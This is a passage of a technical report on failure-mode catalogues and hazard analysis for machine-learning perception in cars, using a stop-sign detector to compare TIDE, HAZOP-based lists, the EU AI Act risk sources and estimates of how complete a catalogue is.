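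The type of an error does not reveal its cause either. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) finds that most of TIDE's localisation errors correspond to failures in the part of the detector that classifies objects, so a team that only improved how the detector places boxes might gain little. Other errors come from the labels. Bolya and colleagues examined one detector's most confident errors on COCO and found that bad annotations caused 50 of the top 100 background errors and 30 of the top 100 localisation errors. A team should check the labels before it rates the failure mode.

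### Video, 3D and safety

Later tools adapt the error types to other tasks. *TIVE* (2022) analyses errors in video, where a model must outline and follow each object. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides localisation errors for three-dimensional boxes into wrong position, wrong size and wrong orientation. It also adds a ranking error for detectors that give less accurate boxes higher confidence.

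*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, replaces IoU with the distance between the centres of the boxes. A detection of the right class counts as correct if it is within 2 metres of an object, and an unmatched one within 4 metres counts as a localisation error. Distances in metres suit the stop-sign detector better than IoU, but the team would have to reduce the 2-metre limit to 1.2 metres. The scheme has no error type for duplicates, so a second box on the same sign counts as a localisation error.

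These divisions still treat a sign missed at 80 metres the same as one missed at 10 metres. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that the same error can be hazardous close to the car and harmless far away. They therefore define hazardous patterns, each pairing a driving scenario with a sequence of errors. One building block for such a pattern is "objects missed within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames".

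For the stop-sign detector, a useful pattern is "sign missed in every frame until the car is 15 metres away". At 50 km/h, a car that starts braking 80 metres from the sign must decelerate at 1.2 m/s² to stop there. If it starts at 15 metres, it must decelerate at 6.4 m/s², which is emergency braking.

Weighting errors by their consequences can also change which detector ranks highest. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares nine detectors and reports that gains on conventional benchmarks may not carry over to safety-oriented criteria. Further safety-oriented training improved scores on both. According to *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), ordinary TIDE analysis is still used alongside such evaluations.

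### Failures of a function

The car industry's seven categories of failure mode are based on what a component has to do: no function, partial function, degraded function (a loss of performance over time), intermittent function, unintended function, exceeding function and delayed function. Campean and colleagues tested them on a system that reads speed-limit signs for cruise control. Its output includes a categorical variable, the speed limit, and a continuous one, the distance to where the limit begins.

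They conclude that "degraded" and "exceeding" do not apply to categorical outputs. A name cannot be slightly too large or a little worn, so any such error is simply a wrong value, which they file under "partial". They also add "early". Without it, one team might call a premature output "unintended" and another "intermittent". The stop-sign detector has the same two kinds of output:

| Category | Name of the sign | Distance to the sign |
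|---|---|---|
| No function | No report of a stop sign | No distance |
| Partial | "No entry" instead of "stop" | Too short |
| Degraded | Not applicable | Error grows as the camera mount works loose |
| Intermittent | Report comes and goes between frames | Value jumps between frames |
| Unintended | Report of a stop sign that does not exist | Distance to that sign |
| Exceeding | Not applicable | Too long |
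| Delayed | First report at 15 metres | Value lags behind the car's movement |
| Early (added) | Report of a sign beyond the next turning, before it matters | Distance to that sign |

The function categories separate distances that are too long from those that are too short, while TIDE combines both under localisation. A car that overestimates the distance brakes too late, and one that underestimates it stops short of the line. TIDE evaluates each image separately, so it has no error type for late or intermittent reports. The function categories do not record which wrong class the detector assigned. An analyst can use the categories to find failure modes, then use the confusion matrix and TIDE to measure how often most of those modes occur.

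"Degraded" doesn't apply to a name reported for a single frame, but it does apply to the detector's first requirement, which sets a detection rate of 95%, because a rate is a continuous variable. If the detector finds 96% of stop signs at release and 92% three years later, its performance has degraded in the industry's sense, even though each report is still either right or wrong. "Exceeding" remains irrelevant, since a rate of 99% meets the requirement.

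Campean and colleagues also make late outputs harder to categorise. They suggest "intermittent" if the system can compensate for the delay and "no function" if the delay is significant. They admit that engineers then have to judge the effect while still naming the failure mode. The original category "delayed" avoids this if the specification sets a time limit.

Molloy and McDermid reach a similar list by adapting HAZOP guidewords to perception. They keep ten, including "early", "late" and "intermittent", and consider merging some of them later because several overlap. For example, "no" and "part of" both mean a false negative. The timing guidewords are the most useful because they describe failures that occurred in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The test car's software recognised only 1.2 seconds before impact that it was about to hit a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, which was too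 late. It had also reclassified her repeatedly, discarding the record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the road. The intermittent classifications would have done less harm if the software had kept that record.

Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which they consider unlikely to be hazardous. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could be hazardous if the car slowed down in traffic.

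### Accurate outputs that contribute to a hazard

All of these lists compare an output with the right answer. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the hazard instead and include outputs that are correct. They divide hazardous outputs by whether the developers could expect them from the requirements and validation, and by whether they are accurate:

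| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | Car measures its distance to a removed lane marking correctly |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundaries seem farther away than they are |
| Unexpected and accurate | Unmanned aircraft avoids another by banking left, the best move it has learned, but the rules require both to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | Car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

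In the lane-marking case, roadworkers have removed the old line and moved the lane, but traces of the line are still visible. The training data did not cover removed markings. The model detects the old line and outputs its correct position and distance. The steering software then keeps the car in a lane that no longer exists, and the car drifts into the path of a vehicle in the next lane. A confusion matrix or TIDE would count the output as correct if the annotators had labelled the old line as a lane marking.

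An output can also meet its requirement and still be unsafe. The requirement allows the detector to place a stop sign up to 1.2 metres from its true position. Suppose that at one junction, an error of more than 1 metre makes the car stop on a pedestrian crossing. An error of 1.1 metres is then hazardous, but no function has failed, so an ordinary FMEA has no row for it.

Smith and colleagues recommend using their modes alongside FMEA, and say that the list is not complete. The distinction between expected and unexpected contributions is the weakest part, because it depends on what the team tested. They concede that the distinction makes little difference to the effect on safety. It is more useful for choosing controls, because better data and training can prevent many expected contributions, while handling unexpected ones depends more on monitors and backup systems in the vehicle.

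Analysts can record many accurate but hazardous outputs as failures by rewriting the function in the worksheet. For example, reporting the old line is correct if the function is "find lane markings", but it is a failure if the function is "find the boundaries of the current lane". The cause of that failure is a lack of images of removed markings. The team also has to update the labels and tests to match the new wording, or it will still score the output as correct.

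### The row for a stop sign on a lorry

A road crew's lorry drives ahead of the car with a stop sign on its open back. The detector reports a real stop sign, in the right place and on the planned path, so it meets all three of Hawkins's requirements. The row therefore uses a narrower function. The ratings are illustrative. The detection rating assumes ordinary labels, so every test would count the report as correct. If the team labelled such signs as "not in force" and tested on them, a detection rating of 3 would be reasonable and the risk priority number would fall to 63.

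| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Function | Report stop signs that apply to the vehicle |
| Failure mode | Report of a stop sign that does not apply |
| Cause: insufficiency | Specification and labels treat every visible stop sign as one to obey |
| Cause: trigger | Lorry ahead carries a stop sign |
| Local effect | Stop sign in the object database, on the planned path |
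| End effect | Abrupt braking, rear-end collision |
| Controls | "Not in force" label; check that the sign stays still relative to the road; map of known stop signs |
| Ratings | Severity 7, occurrence 3, detection 7; risk priority number 147 |

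## How the catalogues are organised and where they disagree

TIDE's six error types belong in the failure-mode column of an FMEA worksheet, while most other catalogues list causes. The catalogues also sort their entries by different principles, so a missed stop sign can fall under several entries in some catalogues and none in others.

### Five ways to sort failures

**Life-cycle stage.** A list sorted by stage, such as Torc's eleven development steps, shows a team when to act and usually who should do it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts 14 failure modes from reported incidents into four categories, which *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) lists as design, development and evaluation, release, and use. The weakness is that a lasting defect belongs to several stages. Outdated data appear under three of Torc's steps, so three groups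 could each add a worksheet row for them, or each leave them to the others.

**System part.** Humbatova and colleagues sort faults by the part of the program or training process that contains them. This suits a developer repairing the data loader who wants all its faults in one place. Mismatches between parts are harder to find in this arrangement. In the swapped-colours example, the car's software and the detector both work as intended, and the fault lies in the connection between them.

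Siva Kumar and colleagues classify failures by intent, separating attacks from accidents, which helps a company decide whether its security or its safety engineers should deal with a failure. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes an older scheme that classifies risks by intent, by whether a human or an AI caused them, and by whether they arose before or after deployment. But a team that finds paint on a stop sign may never learn the motive, so it cannot always tell whether the failure was an attack or an accident.

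**Level in the causal chain.** Sorting entries into causes, failure modes and effects suits an FMEA worksheet best because these levels match its columns, but many lists mix them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) criticises the AI Risk Repository, a large collection of published AI risks, for mixing levels. One of the repository's two classifications is meant to cover causes, but the other also includes some, such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The study of generative AI incidents separates its 41 harms from its 14 failure modes, but it defines a failure mode as the technical or user issue that contributed most directly to the harm. This definition covers both hallucination, which is a failure mode in an FMEA worksheet, and malicious use, which is a cause.

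TIDE and the car industry's function categories classify failures by the form of the output. This makes failure modes easy to list, because a detector's output can go wrong in only a few ways. The distinctions between them matter for safety. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a sign detector in an emergency braking system and lists false confirmations and missed signs separately. It also corrects an earlier assessment that had treated two different failure conditions as equivalent. However, such lists do not show causes, so a sign missed at dusk and a sign missed because of swapped colours are both recorded as "missed".

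### Lists generated with guidewords

People compiled most of the catalogues so far from papers, forum posts, interviews and their own experience. Analysts can also generate a list with HAZOP guidewords. HAZOP starts from deviations in a system's parameters rather than from failure modes, as *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision as a whole:

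1. They modelled how information travels from a scene to the program's output. The model has seven parts: light sources, the medium (such as air), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
2. They listed the parameters of each part, 52 in all. Those of the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.
3. They combined every parameter with 17 guidewords. Seven are standard, such as "no" and "less", and ten concern space or time, such as "behind" and "faster". This gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations.
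4. For each combination, at least three of them looked independently for a meaning, its consequences and any resulting hazard, which here means a loss of information. They then compared their results.
5. They filed each hazard under the part where it first arises, even if it only becomes visible in the algorithm's output.

For the camera's electronics, for example, combining "exposure" with "less" gives a shorter exposure time than expected. The sensor then captures less light, and details disappear in the dark image.

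Some combinations have no sensible meaning and others have several. The final list had 947 entries. Nine experts worked on it for a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) gives the published list 1,470 entries, one more than Carter and colleagues counted.

Such a list needs a lot of filtering. Six experts went through the 947 entries for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. They rejected 552 as not applicable and could not judge another 106 from the images alone, which left 289. They then searched three public datasets for these hazards. KITTI contained the most, with 76 of the 289 (26%).

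Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards they found make images harder to process. The error rates of six stereo programs were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in whole images. This is good evidence that the entries describe difficult images, although the programs matched pixels between two pictures rather than detecting objects.

None of the seven parts is a training set or a labelling step. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, fill this gap with a method called HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. They divide it into 11 nodes, or functions to analyse, at three levels:

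| Level | Nodes | Sample deviation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 3, such as data transmission | No action | No data from the sensor |
| Machine-learning life cycle | 6, such as labelling | Wrong label | Labelling mistake |
| Inside the model | 2, such as feature extraction | Imprecise extraction | Too few layers |

Some guidewords needed new meanings. "Less" originally meant too little of a substance and now means too little data. Qi and colleagues also added five guidewords: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

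"Wrong" is so broad a term that some rows add little detail to it. For the step that sets the training parameters, the deviation is "wrong setting", the hazard is an inappropriate parameter, and one cause is that the user made a mistake with the setting. An analyst still has to work out which setting is wrong and how it affects the vehicle.

The links between levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for a causal connection where the same guideword appears at two levels, as in "no localisation" and "no action". But two analysts may choose different words for the same problem, and a shared word is not evidence that one failure causes the other. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guidewords is subjective and say that better ways of linking the levels are left for future work.

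A collected list mostly contains faults that people have met and reported. A team that generates its list from guidewords can find a hazard before anyone has reported it, but gets no evidence of how often the hazard occurs. The result also depends heavily on the team, and *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that too many or too few guidewords weaken a study. A team can use guidewords to look for missing causes and collected lists to judge which of those causes are realistic.

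### Risk sources in the EU AI Act

A catalogue can also be derived from a law. The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act does not list the AI risks behind these duties, so *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) extracts them from Articles 8 to 15.

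They split the text wherever "shall", "must" or "may" introduced a new statement, which gave 111 candidates. After removing permissions, duties of public bodies and statements without a duty of their own, they had 87 requirements. Four raters then sorted these into three classes:

| Class | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly concerned with AI-specific risks | 27 | 31% |
| Process, such as running a risk management system | 40 | 46% |
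| Documentation | 20 | 23% |

The four raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 overall but only 0.61 for AI-specific risks, the class that matters most for a catalogue. Both figures may overstate agreement, because the raters had already discussed 21 of the 87 requirements while refining their coding rules, and they have similar backgrounds and work for the same organisation.

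Two researchers derived 40 risk sources from the raters' notes. Seventeen concern data, 13 concern the interaction between people and AI, and 10 concern technical weaknesses and attacks. Several, such as "Inaccurate data labels" and "Insufficiently representative data", could go straight into the cause column of the stop-sign detector's worksheet. Others, such as "Unavailability of stopping functionality", belong in the worksheet for the whole vehicle.

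Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum. Article 9 requires providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks, but it names no AI-specific ones, so all 18 of its requirements fall into the process class. None of the 40 entries explicitly covers distribution shift, although most technical catalogues include it. The list has not yet been systematically compared with others, including the Siemens hazard list of 2023.

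### The catalogues side by side

| Catalogue | Organising principle | Entries | Intended user | Worksheet column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intent | 17 | Engineers, incident responders, lawyers | Cause |
| Revised Bosch list, Abrecht and colleagues | Area of work in development | 14 | Teams that build perception for cars | Cause, detection rating |
| Siemens hazards, Schnitzer and colleagues (2023) | Life-cycle stage, type of hazard, system level | 24 | AI developers and experts in the field of use | Cause |
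| Torc template, Schmitt and colleagues | Development step | 37 | Machine-learning teams | Cause, controls |
| Humbatova and colleagues | Part of the program or training process | 92 | Developers and testers | Cause |
| AI-FMEA, Pan and colleagues | System level | 12 | Reliability engineers | Failure mode, cause, controls |
| ISO/PAS 8800 root cause classes | Level in the causal chain | About a page of classes | Car makers and suppliers | Cause |
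| MITRE ATLAS | Step of an attack | 16 tactics, with techniques under each | Security teams | Cause |
| TIDE, Bolya and colleagues | Form of the output | 6 | Developers of detectors | Failure mode |
| Function categories, with the addition by Campean and colleagues | Form of the output | 8 | Car engineers | Failure mode |
| CV-HAZOP, Zendel and colleagues | System part, parameter and guideword | 947, later 1,470 | Builders of test datasets | Cause, mostly triggers |
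| HILLS, Qi and colleagues | System level, node and guideword | 11 nodes | Safety analysts | Cause, controls |
| EU AI Act list, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) | Article of the law | 40 | Compliance teams and AI engineers | Cause |

A list's length is a poor guide to how much it covers. "Brittleness" is one entry in the Bosch list, while CV-HAZOP has six entries for situations that make an image too dark and eight for situations that make it too bright. A long list can therefore repeat an effect many times and still omit whole areas, such as labelling.

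### One missed sign, many entries

Suppose the detector misses a stop sign at dusk because the training set has too few dusk images. Test images at dusk were rare too, and the car now drives more often at that time of day. The table shows where an analyst would probably file the event:

| Catalogue | Likely entry | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch list | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Data gap |
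| Humbatova and colleagues | Too little training data | Data gap |
| HILLS | "Less" at the data collection node | Data gap |
| EU AI Act list | Insufficiently representative data | Data gap |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Data drift | Distribution shift |
| Pan and colleagues | Distribution/concept drift | Distribution shift |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Incomplete testing, or distributional shift | Weak test, or distribution shift |
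| Torc template | Over-reliance on a single metric | Weak test |
| CV-HAZOP | Less exposure than expected | Dark image |
| TIDE | Missed | Wrong output |
| Function categories | No function | Wrong output |
| MITRE ATLAS | None | No attacker was involved |

Even a single paper can put the same event in two places. Pan and colleagues list drift as a failure mode in their table, but in their text they give covariate shift as an example of a training data quality problem.

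An analyst who opens a new row for every matching catalogue entry counts the same misses several times. In the earlier dusk example, 150 of 1,000 stop-sign frames are at dusk, and the detector misses 90 of those. If the analyst records the 90 misses in each of three rows, for "data gap", "distribution shift" and "incomplete testing", the total is 270 misses from only 150 dusk frames.

Dividing the misses among the rows causes the opposite problem. Each row's occurrence rating might fall from 7 to 5, which would lower its risk priority number from 189 to 135. If the team acts only on rows above 150, it would then do nothing about the misses at dusk.

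The entry "incomplete testing" can also lead the team to choose the wrong control. The team could add dusk images to the test set and close the row, but the detector would miss as many signs as before. Nobody noticed the problem because the tests were weak, so weak tests belong in the detection rating.

A team that relies on one catalogue can leave something out. It would have no worksheet row for dusk if it used only MITRE ATLAS, and a failure mode but no cause if it used only TIDE. The EU AI Act list covers the gap in the training data, but has no entry that would prompt the team to ask whether the car will drive more at dusk, so the team might set the occurrence rating too low.

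One way to avoid duplicate rows is to write each candidate row as a sentence of the form "Because of [weakness], the detector [failure] when [trigger]." For example, "Because the training set has too few dusk images, the detector misses a stop sign when the car approaches it at dusk." Entries that produce the same sentence belong in one row, which can name all the catalogues they came from. A second row makes sense if a different control would prevent the miss.

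### Do different lists lead analysts to different failures?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which analysts apply different machine-learning catalogues to the same system and compare the failures they find. Related safety studies compare analysis methods instead. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) tested FMEA against two other techniques in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* compares its four methods on automatic emergency braking.

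The nearest test of lists comes from computer security. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023), in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, asked students and professionals to find threats to a remotely operated airport control tower and to propose security controls. Some used a catalogue of 32 threats written for air traffic management. Others used a general catalogue of 621 threats that runs to about 2,500 pages. Independent experts rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent):

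| Participants | Catalogue | Threats | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 5 pairs | 32 threats | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Students, 4 pairs | 621 threats | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Security experts, 4 people | One of the two | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security experts, 5 people | None | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Professionals without security expertise, 6 people | One of the two | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The choice of catalogue made no clear difference to the students' results, but an experiment with only nine pairs was unlikely to detect a moderate difference. Security experts did significantly better with a catalogue than without one, though the groups were very small. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) had reported that non-experts with a catalogue did as well as experts without one, but the 2023 analysis found too little evidence to confirm this.

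The ratings also do not show whether the groups found the same threats, since two groups can score equally well with different ones. Labunets explains in a doctoral thesis that counting threats would have been meaningless, because participants could copy any number from a catalogue. An experiment on machine-learning lists could avoid this problem by having reviewers remove irrelevant causes without knowing which list each analyst had used. The researchers could then compare the remaining causes across groups.

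Non-expert participants found a catalogue harder to use the larger and less specific it was. One professional who worked without a catalogue saw neighbours get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to "the same two or three items". Experts valued catalogues mainly for their common terminology and for checking that they had forgotten nothing. A team new to machine learning may therefore do better to start with a short list for its own field, such as the Bosch list for perception in cars, and leave CV-HAZOP for a later check by experienced analysts.

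### The row for an underexposed sign

The existing dusk row lists a gap in the training data as the cause. CV-HAZOP's entry on short exposure suggests another. A moving car's camera needs a short exposure to avoid blur, so at dusk it may collect too little light to record the face of a sign. This leaves an ambiguous image, which retraining cannot fix, so this cause needs different controls and its own row.

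To avoid counting misses twice, the team can look at each missed frame and assign it to the new row if a person cannot make out the sign either. If a third of the dusk misses move to the new row, the old row's occurrence rating might fall from 7 to 6, which would lower its risk priority number to 162.

All ratings are illustrative. The detection rating assumes that the team tests with the car's own camera at dusk. If the team used only Hawkins's images, which come from a different camera, a detection rating of 8 would be more realistic and the risk priority number would rise to 360.

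| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | Camera's longest exposure time is too short for dusk |
| Cause: trigger | Car approaches an unlit stop sign at dusk |
| Catalogue entry | CV-HAZOP: camera electronics, exposure, "less" |
| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time |
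| Controls | Brightness check on every frame; lower speed when frames are too dark; map of known stop signs |
| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 5, detection 4; risk priority number 180 |

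## Whether a catalogue can be complete

A catalogue is logically complete if its categories cover every possible case by definition. It is empirically complete if it contains every specific failure mode or cause that will occur in practice. Logical completeness is easy to achieve but often not very useful. Nobody can prove empirical completeness, but a team can estimate how much its list is missing.

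### Covering every case by definition

Every output of a stop-sign detector is either correct or incorrect. A list with those two entries is logically complete, but it doesn't help an analyst decide what to test or control. To make the list useful, someone has to divide "incorrect" into smaller categories, and each division can leave out a case.

Yes-or-no questions are a fairly safe way to divide. For each camera frame, an analyst could ask:

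1. Is there a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres?
2. Does the detector report one?
3. If both answers are yes, is the reported position within 1.2 metres of the true one?

The answers give Hawkins's three failure modes: a missed sign, a false report and a wrong position. The scheme does not cover a detector that reports the same sign twice, both times within 1.2 metres. All three answers are then yes, so the analyst would record the output as correct, although the driving software may plan two stops. To cover this case, the second question must distinguish between no report, one report and several.

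Other divisions miss cases more easily. Suppose a team divides missed signs into small, dark and partly covered ones. A large, well-lit, fully visible sign of a new design then has no category. Adding an "other" category makes the list logically complete, but it is unlikely to prompt anyone to think of new designs.

Whether a catalogue is complete also depends on which outputs count as correct. Reporting a stop sign on a lorry can meet every requirement, so a list of incorrect outputs would omit it until the team changes the specification.

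Exhaustive schemes also grow quickly. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorts traffic scenes by combinations of features. In 1,104 hours of simulated driving, divided into 113,767 segments, 3,702 of the possible classes never occurred. The researchers considered this too many to analyse in detail, so they looked for pairs of features that never appeared together. The scheme alone does not show whether a missing class is impossible or merely rare.

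### Three premises against empirical completeness

The case against empirical completeness starts from the open environment, since nobody can list everything a car may meet on the road. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), ISO 21448 explicitly allows for unknown situations that the training data do not cover, and sets out a process for reducing them and their effects.

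Analysts can also mistake a condition that accompanies a failure for its cause. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a network of linked conditions that analysts revise as they learn more. In its hypothetical example, they add traffic density as a trigger for missed objects, and the revised network satisfies both the experts and the benchmark. The real cause could still be a condition that nobody recorded. For the stop-sign detector, it could be spray from other cars' tyres, which is worse in heavy traffic, and the list would then include heavy traffic but omit spray.

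This premise is sound for triggers but weaker for failure modes, because a detector that outputs names and positions can only go wrong in a few ways, whatever the surroundings. It also supports only the conclusion that nobody can know a list is complete, not that every list has gaps, since a list might happen to contain every cause that will ever affect a particular car.

Another premise is that future techniques will bring new failures. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that made a self-driving car stop or leave its lane by projecting false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings. Developers can often fix the weakness by retraining the model on the new images, but attackers adapt, creating a cycle of "whack-a-mole". New kinds of system also bring new failures, as Microsoft's additions to its catalogue of agent failures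 show.

A catalogue that covers a whole field can grow as new techniques introduce new failure modes. This is only partly true of a catalogue for one release of a detector with fixed weights. Later techniques cannot add faults to the development of a finished model, such as labelling errors, although the team may not have found all the existing ones. But someone can still invent a new attack after the release.

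The last premise concerns how finely a list divides its cases. "Half-covered sign" can be one entry, or three for branches, snow and parked lorries. Snow can be divided again into wet and dry, and the division has no natural end. "Complete" therefore has no clear meaning until someone fixes the level of detail, though this does not show that a list is missing anything. The rule for worksheet rows also works here, which is to divide an entry only where the cases need different controls.

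*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures how the level of detail affects apparent gaps. It calculates the share of situations in use that belong to a state with too few examples in the data. It divides 1,533 recordings of human movement first into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding sensor tilt, and then into 78 by adding movement intensity. This share rises with each refinement, although the recordings stay the same.

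Pal and colleagues divided another movement dataset still more finely and found that about 95% of situations belonged to states with fewer than five examples. They found the same share in 275 hospital admissions and conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use. The match is weak evidence for that, because they chose how finely to divide each dataset and a different choice would have given a different percentage.

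### Completeness within fixed limits

The best reply to all three premises is that a list can be complete relative to a fixed ODD, a fixed type of model and a fixed level of detail. This makes completeness a meaningful claim, but a team that wants to defend it needs:

- an ODD with measurable limits, and a reliable way for the car to recognise when it has left them
- fixed versions of the weights, software and camera
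- a written rule for when two failures belong to the same type
- a sample of driving that represents the ODD and is large enough to reveal any type above a chosen frequency.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, calculate how large such a sample has to be for traffic on German motorways. They used a neural network to sort recorded scenarios into categories. They then added an imaginary category that nobody had yet seen, gave it a probability, and simulated random draws until every category had appeared at least once. The table shows how many scenarios were enough in 95% of the simulations:

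| Known categories | Unseen category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

If a hypothetical unseen category has a probability of 1 in 1,000, dividing the same traffic into 253 categories instead of 64 raises the requirement ninefold, because some of the known categories are then rarer than the hypothetical one. At 1 in 100,000, the number of categories hardly matters, since the hypothetical category is nearly always the last to appear. The figures are approximate because the researchers ran 100,000 simulations, and the intended precision would have taken trillions. But the earlier formula for the chance of missing a condition, (1 − p)^n, gives similar numbers for the 64 categories, since it falls to 5% at about n = 3/p.

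Roßberg and colleagues had 14,058 scenarios, enough only for the least demanding case in the table. They had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight on were about equally common. This is not so on a real motorway, so the calculated frequencies do not describe real traffic. A team that wants to use this method to support a claim about real traffic needs an unbalanced sample, and even then the claim covers only categories above the chosen frequency.

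### Evidence that a list is nearly complete

People who compile catalogues often ask practitioners what is missing. Developers who checked Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy of deep-learning faults named only seven problems they thought it lacked. According to the paper, three of these were ordinary coding errors, one was an effect rather than a cause, and three fitted existing entries. This is weak evidence of completeness, because the developers had not seen the full list and could name only faults they had noticed.

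The team building the taxonomy stopped reading forum posts and code when a round produced no new intermediate categories. That last round still produced 13 new fault types from 48 relevant items, or roughly one for every four. The interviews then added 27 more types and two intermediate categories. The specific entries that an analyst would copy into a worksheet were therefore still growing in number after the five broadest categories had settled.

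Repeated literature reviews that arrive at the same entries can also suggest that a list is nearly complete, but reviews often draw on each other. The Siemens hazards, for example, come partly from the Bosch list, so agreement between the two is not fully independent. The Bosch list gained new concerns when it was revised, and Siva Kumar and colleagues were right to call their own list a "living document".

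Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, provide a more independent test because the catalogue's compilers did not choose the events. A team can draw a random sample of incidents, have two people independently match each one to a catalogue entry, and count those that fit none. The team has to exclude "other" and similarly broad entries, since every incident fits them.

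Such a check works better for failure modes and effects than for causes. A report may record that a car drove past a stop sign, but it rarely contains enough detail to show whether the cause was a labelling error or swapped colour channels. Databases also leave out failures that nobody noticed or that did no harm.

### Estimating what is missing

Statistics can turn a sample of failures into an estimate of what a list lacks. Suppose a team investigates 200 stop signs that its cars missed and finds the cause of each miss. A "type" here is a cause, such as a half-covered sign. The team finds 30 types:

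| Times the type occurred | Number of types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | f1 = 12 | 12 |
| Twice | f2 = 6 | 12 |
| Three times or more | 12 | 176 |
| Total | S = 30 | n = 200 |

It would be a mistake to treat each type's share of the sample as its true probability. The shares add up to one, so, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, nothing is left for types that have not yet occurred. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, corrects this. The probability that the next failure is of an unseen type is about

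f1/n = 12/200 = 6%

In the team's sample of 200 failures, 12 have a type that does not occur among the other 199. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is therefore 6%. At that rate, the team can expect to investigate about 17 more failures before it finds a new type.

The Chao1 estimate gives a lower bound on the total number of types:

S + f1²/(2 × f2) = 30 + 144/12 = 42

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show where the formula comes from. If all types were equally common, the numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice (f0, f1 and f2) would approximately satisfy f1/f0 = 2 × f2/f1. With the team's figures, this gives f0 = 12. Real types differ in frequency, and the rarer ones are more likely to be absent from the sample, so the true number of unseen types tends to be higher. *Estimating and comparing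 microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* gives the full formula, which multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n and changes the estimated total from 42 to 41.9. If no type has occurred exactly twice, the added term becomes f1(f1 − 1)/2, also multiplied by (n − 1)/n.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought such methods from ecology, where they estimate numbers of undiscovered species, to software testing. One of the formulas predicts how many new types the next m failures will reveal:

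f0 × [1 − (1 − f1/(n × f0 + f1))^m]

For another 200 failures, the result is 7.6. The team can use this to decide whether the extra investigation is worthwhile. Ecologists advise against predicting much beyond twice the original sample size, so 200 more failures is about the limit.

The number of missing types is much less certain than these figures suggest. Schmitz and Rahmann review other simple estimators, which give quite different totals for the same 200 failures:

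| Estimator | Formula | Total types |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing coverage | S/(1 − f1/n) | 32 |
| First-order jackknife | S + f1 | 42 |
| Second-order jackknife | S + 2 × f1 − f2 | 48 |

In tests, simple estimators based on the number of types seen once tended to underestimate the total when samples were small and the types differed greatly in frequency. Causes of failure probably also differ greatly in frequency, so the estimate of 42 is best read as meaning that there are at least a dozen more causes to find.

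### When the estimates mislead

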